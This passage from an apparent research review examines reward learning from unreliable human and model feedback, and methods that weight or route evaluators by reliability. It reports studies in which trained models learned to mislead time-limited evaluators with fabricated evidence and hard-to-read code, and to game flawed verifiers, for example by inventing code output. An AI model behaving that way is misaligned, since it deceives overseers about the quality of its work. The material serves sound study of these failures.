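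The evaluators tried about as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed. The trained question-answering model still made up evidence, but the evidence was more relevant and the arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote. In one case, a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests passed every test the evaluator wrote.

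Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning as such. But the researchers didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so the study can't show that more competent ones would have caught the trained models' errors.

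### Why the re-examination matters

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. Their full account, published by ICLR Blogposts, describes two problems with the question-answering task.

The training code cut every passage to 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), from an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the possible answers and the argument itself, without the passage. Since the model often couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the model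 could learn little from training except how to sound persuasive.

With the original code and the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the simulated part of the result: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions to show which quotations came from the passage. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy going from about 49% to 72%.

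A further run kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passage. As expected, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This fits poorly with the re-examination's claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. Access to the text clearly determined whether the model learned to answer correctly or learned very little, but something about the older model or its instructions must also have contributed to the original decline.

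Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the runs with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, but they found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read, but nobody has tested this.

The original team replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. People with limited time can't check every claim against a long article, so a reward model without the article was meant to simulate them. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they had never prompted or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. Their defence of their intentions is reasonable, but they conceded the main point about realism. The human evaluators had three minutes to consult the passage, whereas the reward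 model had nothing to check against, and yet the paper presented this setup as standard.

I read the experiment as a demonstration of the extreme case, in which the evaluator can barely detect errors and the model has little chance of being right. The measurements of human evaluators are still valid, and they show that persuasion learned from a blind reward model can carry over to people, but they reveal little about how often ordinary training has this effect. The corrected run is consistent with the calculation about the third draft, since training favoured correct answers when the model could produce them and the evaluator could check them.

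### How much error training tolerates

Another objection is that training works well even when the rewards contain many mistakes, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reported in September 2026 for medical, legal and financial questions. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on rubric scores from 12 model judges, then had three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) score the results. The table shows some of the outcomes for an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions.

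| Judge used in training | Agreement with the stronger models | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Mistral 4 small | 66% | 0.27 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |

A judge that disagreed with the stronger models on a third of the criteria still produced a large improvement. Yet training with Qwen3 8B, which disagreed on less than a quarter, made the model worse, and the researchers couldn't determine why. The results support the claim that a cheap judge can be a good choice, but they also show that the overall rate of disagreement is a poor guide to which one to choose.

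These were the judges' natural errors, and the researchers neither separated random errors from systematic ones nor tested for reward hacking. The stronger models supplied both the standard for agreement and the final scores, so a medical answer with an error they all missed would count as good in both. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is reassuring about common errors but not about rare or difficult ones. The study's findings therefore don't extend to the worked example, where the evaluator can't see the defect.

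An earlier study from an overlapping team did control the type of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems and, for randomly chosen prompts, reversed the test results of every answer. Doing this for up to 20% of prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of more than four. Because the training compares answers to the same prompt, reversing all their results exactly reverses the training signal from that prompt. If this happens with probability p, the average signal keeps 1 − 2p of its strength, so at 20% it keeps 60% and still points in the right direction.

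Because the researchers drew the reversals afresh each time, the model had no pattern to exploit. They note that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". When they replaced the tests with model judges, whose mistakes follow patterns, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They did only one run with each judge, and the smaller one may have made more mistakes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patterned errors.

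To isolate the effect of verifier errors, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals and introduced chosen kinds of error into the verifier. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability depends on other features of the question or answer.

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as did many systematic false alarms, even extreme ones. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. Systematic misses did much more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the code's output. It ended with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under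 an accurate verifier, according to the review by Gupta and Joshi.

The two words led to different results because "certainly" tended to precede ordinary working, while "python" came with made-up calculations. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer led to fewer errors at the start but produced a worse model than accepting them on both sides.

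Errors on hidden defects are systematic in this sense, because raters who miss the defect tend to prefer the more polished output, and a model can easily learn to produce polish. The average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose one pair in ten contains a hidden defect, and raters label 90% of the other pairs correctly. If they are right on 44% of the hidden-defect pairs, their overall accuracy is still about 85%. Random errors at a 15% rate would do little harm in the Python experiment. But the labels on the hidden-defect pairs are wrong more often than right, and good labels on the other pairs may do nothing to correct them.

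This doesn't make the bad outcome certain. Egashira and colleagues used artificial errors on simple arithmetic, and almost all the training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used models from the Qwen family. Their review also largely excludes reward models trained on human preferences, the category the worked example belongs to. Still, the evidence on systematic errors is what applies to the example, and it is much less comforting than the results on random ones.

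Competent feedback may not be needed for every label. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate verifier at one training step in ten mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off too early, though preventing a collapse required it at every second step. Moya and colleagues prove that auditing whether some accepted answers are actually correct can reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers, if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the flawed reward. In their language-model experiment, audits reversed a decline in correctness caused by the verifier's rewards.

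## Weighting preferences by estimated reliability

Audits correct a flawed reward with information from outside the feedback. A cheaper idea is to keep the labels and give more weight to the raters who deserve it. The simplest way to do this is to add a term for the rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B by rater s) = σ(β_s · (r(A) − r(B)))

All raters share the scores r, but each has a reliability parameter β_s that multiplies the score difference. A rater with β = 1 follows the ordinary formula. At β = 0 the scores have no effect, and the rater chooses at random. At β = −1 the rater favours the lower-scoring answer as consistently as a rater with β = 1 favours the higher-scoring one. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, these three raters choose A 82%, 50% and 18% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it 68% of the time.

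The parameter also determines how far a label moves the scores. In this example, a vote for B from a rater with β = 1 shifts the scores in B's favour by an amount proportional to 0.82. That figure falls to 0.34 if β = 0.5 and to 0 if β = 0. If β = −1, a vote for B increases A's lead, because it counts as evidence for A under the formula.

An older model, Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, instead mixes correct and reversed answers:

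P(A preferred to B by rater s) = q_s · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q_s) · σ(r(B) − r(A))

With probability q the rater reports the choice that the ordinary formula would produce, and otherwise reports the opposite. A random clicker has q = 0.5, and someone who always reverses their choice has q = 0. The two models give similar predictions for close pairs but not for lopsided ones:

| Score difference | Chance of picking the better answer, β = 0.5 | Same, Crowd-BT with q = 0.8 |
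|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 69% |
| 6 | 95% | 80% |

When β multiplies the difference between two outputs' scores, any rater with a positive β is almost always right once the difference is large enough. Crowd-BT caps a rater's accuracy at q however large the difference is, so it better describes an untrained reader comparing a sound proof with a fatally flawed one. But both models give each rater a single number, so neither can describe someone who judges emails well and proofs badly. That would require a β that varies with the query.

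### What one expert's vote is worth

Suppose a developer knows how often each rater is right, the raters err independently, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. Bayes' rule then gives a vote from a rater who is right with probability p a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be the better one. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A lay rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Five lay raters who disagree with the expert have a combined weight of 2.03, so the expert's choice stands, with a 54% chance of being right. A sixth brings their total to 2.43, and the chance that the expert is right falls to 44%. In an unweighted vote, two lay raters would outvote the expert.

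If p = σ(β · d) for a pair with score difference d, then the weight ln(p/(1 − p)) equals β · d. On a pair where an expert with β = 1 is right 90% of the time, a lay rater with β = 0.18 is right 60% of the time.

A rater who judges single outputs has two error rates, and this changes the weights in a useful way. If m is the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, a verdict that the output is faulty adds ln((1 − m)/f) to the log-odds of a fault, and an approval adds ln(m/(1 − f)), which is negative for a useful rater. For the three people who each checked 100 clauses for a missing liability cap, the weights are:

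| Evaluator | "The cap is missing" | "The clause is sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Compares each clause with the original | +2.20 | −2.20 |
| Skims | +2.20 | −0.64 |
| Approves everything | never says this | 0 |

The skimmer's complaints deserve as much weight as the careful evaluator's because the skimmer rarely complains without cause. The skimmer's approvals deserve much less weight. A single reliability score would average the two kinds of feedback and lose most of what the skimmer contributes.

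The calculation depends heavily on the raters voting independently. If six lay raters all choose the more polished output, and so always vote alike, their six votes contain no more information than one, and their combined weight should be 0.41 rather than 2.43.

This weighting also requires good estimates of p. An expert who answers 18 of 20 test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The corresponding weights range from about 0.8 to 4.4, so with the correct weight, two lay raters might outvote this expert, or the expert might outvote ten of them.

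### Estimating reliability from the labels

Known answers are expensive, so statisticians have long tried to do without them. The usual tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting the model as if that estimate were correct. In 1979 Dawid and Skene used it to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, apply it to the β model in an algorithm called BoRaEM, which works as follows:

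1. Set every item's score to zero and every rater's β to 0.8, which assumes that everyone is fairly reliable.
2. For each comparison, multiply the rater's β by the winner's score minus the loser's to get η. Then compute κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η), which is 1/4 when η is zero and shrinks as η moves away from zero in either direction. With these values in place, the likelihood becomes a quadratic function, which is easy to maximise.
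3. Hold the βs fixed and solve for the scores. A rater whose β is close to zero has almost no influence here.
4. Hold the scores fixed and update each rater's β to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the winner's current score minus the loser's, and the sums run over that rater's comparisons.
5. Alternate steps 3 and 4 several times, rescale the scores, and return to step 2. Stop when the fit barely improves.

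Because every rater starts with the same β, the first useful set of scores is close to what an unweighted fit would give. The model then gives more weight to raters who agree with those scores and less to those who disagree, and the scores change accordingly.

In step 4, BoRaEM also adds a term to the denominator that pulls β towards zero for raters with few labels. Suppose a rater has made four comparisons, all between items whose scores differ by 1, and picked the higher-scoring item in three of them. If β starts at 0.8, the update changes it to 0.51. With 40 comparisons and the same success rate, the update changes it to 0.95. A rater who picked the higher-scoring item only once in four comparisons would get −0.51, and the next round would count that rater's votes in reverse.

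Each round of EM improves the fit, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best. Shejole and colleagues prove that each refitting step lands close to its own optimum, assuming all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Within that range, even a perfect rater picks the better item at most 55% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't cover the clear-cut comparisons that reveal most about a rater.

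### Why honest raters can look like adversaries

The labels depend on β and the scores only through the product β_s · (r(A) − r(B)), so different combinations can fit the labels equally well. For example, the product stays the same if we add a constant to every score, or if we double every score and halve every β. BoRaEM removes both ambiguities by centring the scores on zero and fixing their spread.

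The third ambiguity is more serious, because reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves each product unchanged. Suppose the sound proof scores one point more than the flawed one, the mathematician has β = 1, and the three lay raters each have β = −0.5. Now suppose instead that the flawed proof scores one point more, the mathematician has β = −1, and the lay raters each have β = 0.5. These values make the only competent rater look like an adversary. Both versions give the same probability to every possible set of votes, so collecting more votes can't show which is right.

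To choose between a ranking and its reverse, the developer needs an assumption or information from outside the votes. BoRaEM's positive starting values amount to an assumption that raters are mostly right. Shejole and colleagues report identical performance when they start every β at a negative value instead. The symmetry implies that a negative start produces the reversed ranking, so they probably corrected the direction before measuring accuracy, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the right direction.

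Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP*, tested how much their method depends on most raters being reliable. The method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a positive or negative trust value for each rater along with a neural reward model. It starts with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every rater, so the majority sets the initial direction of the reward. The method found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated raters and one who reversed every preference, but the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversaries.

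A larger test used ten raters, in every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial. The method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and was close to chance when the two groups were equal in size. The number of random raters mattered much less. The reward model's starting values mattered a great deal. When they were large and random, the model found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary.

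Known answers remove the need for a majority. In principle, one pair whose better answer is known is enough to fix the sign, provided the estimated scores for that pair differ clearly. One rater known to be better than chance is also enough. But a single anchor of either kind may not suffice if raters don't judge the same material. Hosseini and colleagues' theorem on recovering scores and trust values requires shared comparisons to link the raters, so it doesn't cover a lawyer who labels only contracts and a mathematician who labels only proofs. Each person's labels may give no information about how to weigh the other's.

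### Small gains on ordinary data

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of judgements that real crowd workers made about questions with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, making about 250,000 comparisons. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, making about 12,000 comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly.

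| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, equal weights | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| β model fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating everyone's reliability improved accuracy by a fifth of a percentage point on the faces and about one and a half points on the passages. The gain on the faces may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps, which left fewer bad raters to find. Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM on the passages. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. It took under 7 seconds on the faces, compared with 83 for gradient descent on the same model and 138 for Crowd-BT.

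Reliability estimates helped much more when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data. Some spammers clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of spammers rose to 44% of the workforce, the accuracy of the equal-weight methods dropped substantially, while BoRaEM and the other methods based on the β model held up best.

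The extra parameters can also make results worse. In simulations without adversaries, the equal-weight model beat BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when data were sparse, because a few labels per rater aren't enough to estimate reliability well. The case for weighting is therefore strongest when raters differ greatly and each has labelled many items. It is weak for a screened workforce in which each person contributes few labels.

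### Methods for training language models

The face experiment ranks a fixed list of items. A language model keeps producing new answers, so its developers need weights they can apply when training a reward model or the language model itself.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match what that annotator really values. Unlike BoRaEM, it bases this adjustment on an explicit model of annotators' knowledge and judgement. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. The abstract describes a setting in which annotators are likely to be unreliable, but does not specify whether they were real or simulated, or how large the improvement was.

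There is more evidence for Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also an ICML paper. For each annotator, RGPO estimates a table of how often they answer "A", "B" or "tie" when the true preference is A, B or a tie. It uses expectation-maximization (EM) to alternate between estimating these tables and estimating the probable true preference for each pair. If there are no ties and each annotator is equally accurate whether the true preference is A or B, estimating the true preference reduces to the log-odds vote.

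RGPO then discards pairs that it classifies as ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs where reliable annotators agree. This weighting is mild, since a pair with evenly split votes gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous pair gets less than 1.

The main test used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 real annotators, some of them domain experts. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on it using direct preference optimisation, with and without RGPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, RGPO raised the score from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates, RGPO scored 35.8% and 42.5%, so the estimates accounted for nearly all the gain. Results for Qwen2.5 7B were less consistent, and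 with the same training method RGPO lowered its Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

A second test used HelpSteer2, which also has labels from real people but doesn't identify them. The researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one person, so "annotator 3" was whoever had supplied the third rating. RGPO still improved most scores. This casts some doubt on the claim that the method works by finding reliable people, since the third ratings presumably came from many different people. RGPO also increased the share of pairs classified as ties from about 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2 and 29% on MultiPref, so some of its benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about helped less than RGPO did, but discarding the pairs they disagreed on could still have helped.

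Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model under training to help decide which labels are correct. If the model gives probability p to the annotator's choice and the annotator has reliability η, the method estimates the chance that the label is right as

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

In log-odds terms, this adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to ln(η/(1 − η)), so the model's prediction counts as a second vote. Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. An annotator's reliability is the average w of their labels, and the method updates it during training.

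Suppose a lawyer with η = 0.9 prefers the plain clause that keeps the liability cap, but the model gives that choice a probability of only 5%. The label's weight is then 0.32, so training mostly pushes towards the polished clause without the cap. This helps if the lawyer misclicked, but it does harm if the model learned its preference from other raters who missed something the lawyer noticed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

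The main RE-PO experiments don't distinguish between raters. The data, built from prompts in the UltraFeedback collection, don't identify who made each label, so the researchers assigned every label to one virtual annotator. With an initial reliability of 0.9, adding RE-PO to direct preference optimisation raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5%. With initial values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, so more than half of the gain depended on this setting.

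Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref's 227 real annotators, estimating a separate reliability for each. The win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. To check the reliability estimates, they simulated up to two annotators by adding noise to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimates closely tracked the true values. This shows that the method can measure added noise, which is easier than detecting a mistake that raters share.

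TriTrust-PBRL has so far been tested only on simulated robots with simulated raters. In one task, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and one of the four raters always prefers the worse attempt. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the best competing method, while training with equal weights barely succeeded. In a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversary, TriTrust-PBRL learned faster and performed better by the end than a version that used Crowd-BT's mixture of correct and reversed answers.

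An adversary can be more useful than a random rater, because the method can flip preferences that are consistently reversed. In the walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random raters with an adversary raised the average final reward from 263 to 533. But when Hosseini and colleagues made an adversary reverse its preferences only some of the time, its trust value settled near zero or slightly above. A lay rater who judges most pairs well but is fooled by hidden defects is more like this inconsistent adversary than the consistent one. The method would reduce that rater's weight on every pair instead of correcting the wrong votes.

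### Reliability or conformity

The two studies with real annotators measured success mainly by whether a language model preferred the trained model's answers. They didn't measure whether those answers contained fewer errors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects better error detection.

Their shared dataset, MultiPref, gives a reason for doubt, because Zhang and colleagues found that few of its disagreements involve errors. An annotator who likes short answers in a group that likes long ones will therefore get a low reliability score without having missed any errors. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing such a person's votes could override a legitimate minority view. A developer also can't easily separate the groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of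 preference among annotators, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

When disagreement does come from errors, weighting raters by conformity can be worse than not weighting them at all. Suppose a mathematician and three lay raters judge many pairs of proofs, each with a sound proof and a smoother but flawed one. The mathematician picks the sound proof 90% of the time, and each lay rater independently picks the flawed one 80% of the time. An algorithm that starts from the majority's choices will get the accuracies backwards, estimating that the lay raters are right 80% of the time and the mathematician 10%. It will give each lay vote a weight of 1.39 and the mathematician's a weight of −2.20. The mathematician's vote for a sound proof will then count against that proof, instead of for it as in an unweighted vote.

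Testing raters on questions with known answers would prevent this only if the questions contained the same kind of defect. In the earlier calculation, raters labeled 85% of all pairs correctly but only 44% of those with a hidden defect. A test on a random sample of pairs would give each of these raters a weight of 1.73, so two of them would outvote an expert who is right 95% of the time and has a weight of 2.94. The test would measure the raters' average accuracy correctly, but on pairs with hidden defects, where expertise matters most, each rater's weight should be −0.24.

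More labels don't solve the problem either. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* (2026), which estimates a separate reliability for each model judge, warns that extra data can make a result "more confidently wrong" if the method for combining judgements is mistaken. The warning was about equal weighting, but it applies just as well to reliability weights that assume independent errors. The BT-σ method in *Who can we trust?* (2026) also estimates the reliability of model judges without human labels. If the judges share a blind spot, their agreement will raise their estimated reliability too.

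One response is to let reliability depend on the comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the chance that a label is reversed from features of the pair. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a model judge to look for signs of cognitive bias and lower β for the comparisons where it finds them. Lowering β could reduce the weight of votes swayed by polish, even if it swayed every rater. This works only to the extent that the judge can tell a biased choice from a sound one, so it moves part of the competence problem from the raters to the judge.

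No weighting can recover an error that nobody noticed, because the votes contain no evidence of it. The training record can't reveal such an error either in the result by Moya and colleagues. If all four people choose the smoother proof for its smoothness, any set of positive weights produces the same winner, and the votes give no reason to make the weights negative.

Careful raters can also give misleading feedback. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an evaluator who sees only part of what a system did and follows the standard choice formula, given what they believe happened. They prove that under certain conditions, training on this evaluator's feedback is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, or that goes to unnecessary lengths to impress. The evaluator is as consistent as the formula allows, so estimating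 reliability from consistency would not reveal the problem.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes to model what evaluators believed when they gave their feedback. If a developer knows that a reader saw only the final line of a proof, the reader's approval is evidence about that line and not about the steps before it. The paper also analyses when ambiguity remains even with such a model. In the proof example, the developer still couldn't tell from the approval whether the earlier steps were correct.

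## Choosing an evaluator for each task

A developer who knows that lay raters overlook missing liability caps can send liability clauses to a lawyer instead of reweighting labels afterwards. Deciding which evaluator will judge which output is called routing, and it requires some idea of how reliable each evaluator is on each kind of task.

### Reliability that depends on the question

A rater-specific β gives each person one level of reliability for everything. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let it vary with the pair as well:

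P(A preferred to B by rater s) = σ(β_s(A, B) · (r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a lawyer has β = 1 on contracts and 0.1 on proofs, a mathematician has the reverse, and the better answer in each pair always scores 1.5 points higher. Each is right 82% of the time in their own field and 54% in the other's. If half the pairs are contracts and half are proofs, assigning the pairs at random gives 68% correct labels, while assigning them by field gives 82%. Estimating a single β per person would make the two look equally reliable, so it would provide no basis for choosing between them on either task.

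Daniels-Koch and Freedman measured how much choosing the right evaluator helps in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four synthetic teachers compared pairs of attempts. Each teacher's β was highest for one kind of behaviour and fell off in a bell curve around it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

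| Choice of teacher and pairs | Pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher, similar attempts | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, similar attempts with uncertain rewards | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Always asking the most expert teacher more than tripled the reward on the walking task, a gain far larger than the variation between runs. The gain on the pole task was 360 points with a standard error of about 210, so with five runs it could be due to chance.

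The program could choose the best teacher only because it could read every β directly from the simulation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't feasible with real people, so their figures show the benefit of knowing each person's expertise perfectly, rather than the benefit a developer can expect. Testing 50 evaluators with 20 questions on each of ten kinds of task takes 10,000 judgements, and the resulting estimates of expertise still have a wide margin of error.

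Some pairs also fall outside everyone's expertise. In the simulation, this happens when the two attempts belong to different teachers' specialities, so the pair is far from the centre of either. Daniels-Koch and Freedman avoided such pairs by choosing attempts that resembled each other. This lowered the average on the pole task, possibly because the reward model learns little from near-identical attempts. They got the best result on that task by also favouring pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

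This remedy doesn't carry over well to language models. Two answers to the same prompt are already about the same subject, so the difficulty comes from prompts that combine several subjects, such as a request for a contract with a pricing formula.

### Human labels or a model's

Often the practical choice is whether to pay a person at all. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, present a router called HyPER that divides preference comparisons between people and a language model. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a post for the research institute Ai2, explains the procedure:

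1. Collect a human label and a GPT-4 label for every pair. The researchers built MultiPref for this purpose.
2. Create mixed datasets in which some pairs keep the human label and the rest take GPT-4's. Train a reward model on each mix and measure its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer.
3. Describe each mix by counting the pairs of various kinds that went to humans, such as those with long prompts or with two very similar answers.
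4. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts.
5. Generate new candidate mixes, predict their scores without training anything, and use the mix with the highest prediction.

HyPER estimates which kinds of pair produce a better reward model when people label them, not who was right about any particular pair. This avoids treating agreement as competence, but it makes RewardBench the standard for judging the value of human labels. If the benchmark contains no contracts with missing caps, a person who catches a missing cap adds nothing to the predicted score.

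The chosen mixes beat both all-human and all-GPT-4 labels by 7 to 13% on RewardBench. On MultiPref, a mix with human labels for about 37% of the pairs outperformed human labels for all of them. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the advantage was only 2 to 3%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to practical benefit, since HyPER selects mixes to do well on RewardBench.

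Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, gained most from human labels. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that the most complex may be as hard for people as for the model, or harder. If so, a developer should send people the tasks where their advantage over the model is largest, which aren't necessarily the hardest ones. Which tasks those are depends on both the model and the evaluators. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and HyPER treats all human raters as one kind of evaluator, so the 37% is a result for a particular model and workforce. A lawyer could have a large advantage on a complex contract even if a crowd worker has none.

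### A router for reward models

Reward models also have different strengths. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Wu and Lu (2025) choose one of four small reward models for each pair of answers. This takes less computation than running all four and taking a vote.

The router learns in two stages. Before training begins, each reward model judges about 50,000 pairs that people have already labelled, and a small language model learns to predict which reward model will be right. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the reward models, counting a win for one over another when the first is right about a pair and the second is wrong. During training, the router keeps an uncertain estimate of how useful each reward model is for pairs like the current one. It draws a random value from each estimate and picks the model with the highest,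 so a model that looks second-best still gets some pairs and its estimate can rise if it does well.

Training with this router beat the best single reward model on all five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. A direct test of the first stage shows where the gain comes from. The table gives the share of pairs each method judged correctly, excluding pairs that all four models got wrong. The familiar pairs come from a dataset used to train the router, and the new ones come from RewardBench 2.

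| Evaluator | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New: precise instructions | New: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 90.3% | 87.9% | 65.6% | 86.8% |
| Best single model on new pairs | 81.4% | 87.7% | 68.4% | 81.2% |
| Best single model on mathematics | 81.1% | 85.3% | 70.9% | 90.1% |
| Random choice | 79.8% | 84.5% | 66.0% | 82.8% |

The router is excellent on familiar data but barely better than one good model on new data. On precise instructions, it does no better than choosing at random. A simple rule that sent mathematics and precise instructions to the model in the third row would have beaten the router on both, but a developer would have had to know that model's strengths in advance.

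In a simulation with known answers, the second stage raised the router's accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.2%. Its training signal is also questionable, because a choice counts as successful when the resulting label has a low training loss. A low loss means that the language model already tends towards the answer the label favours. Labels from a reward model that catches one of the language model's habitual mistakes will therefore have high losses at first, and the router may learn to avoid that reward model.

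### One checker for each class of task

Most published training pipelines use something closer to the crude rule. The developer sorts prompts into classes when building the dataset and assigns an evaluator to each class, so the choice of evaluator is settled before training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete example from the software company ServiceNow. The last column of the table is inferred from how each verifier works.

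| Task class | Share of training | What earns reward | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40% | The final answer matches the known one | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Code | 25% | The program passes every test | Bugs that the tests don't cover |
| Logic puzzles | 15% | A program for that type of puzzle accepts the solution | The explanation |
| Instruction following | 10% | The share of stated constraints that the answer meets | Whether the text is accurate or well written |
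| Function calling | 10% | The right function name, with valid arguments | Whether the user got what they needed |

Each verifier is very good at detecting the kind of error it checks for but can't detect other kinds. For example, a verifier that checks only stated constraints will give full marks to a summary with invented facts if the only constraint was to write three bullet points and the summary has three.

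Running different evaluators side by side can also give faster ones more influence over training, unless the sampling is corrected. Function calls are quick to write and check, so early in Pardinas and colleagues' training run they made up 20.5% of completed answers instead of the intended 10%, while logic puzzles made up 5.7% instead of 15%. The researchers corrected this by multiplying each class's sampling weight by its intended share divided by its actual share, within limits. At those early figures, logic puzzles would get 2.6 times their usual weight and function calls about half. By the checkpoint they chose, the shares were within a tenth of a percentage point of the intended ones.

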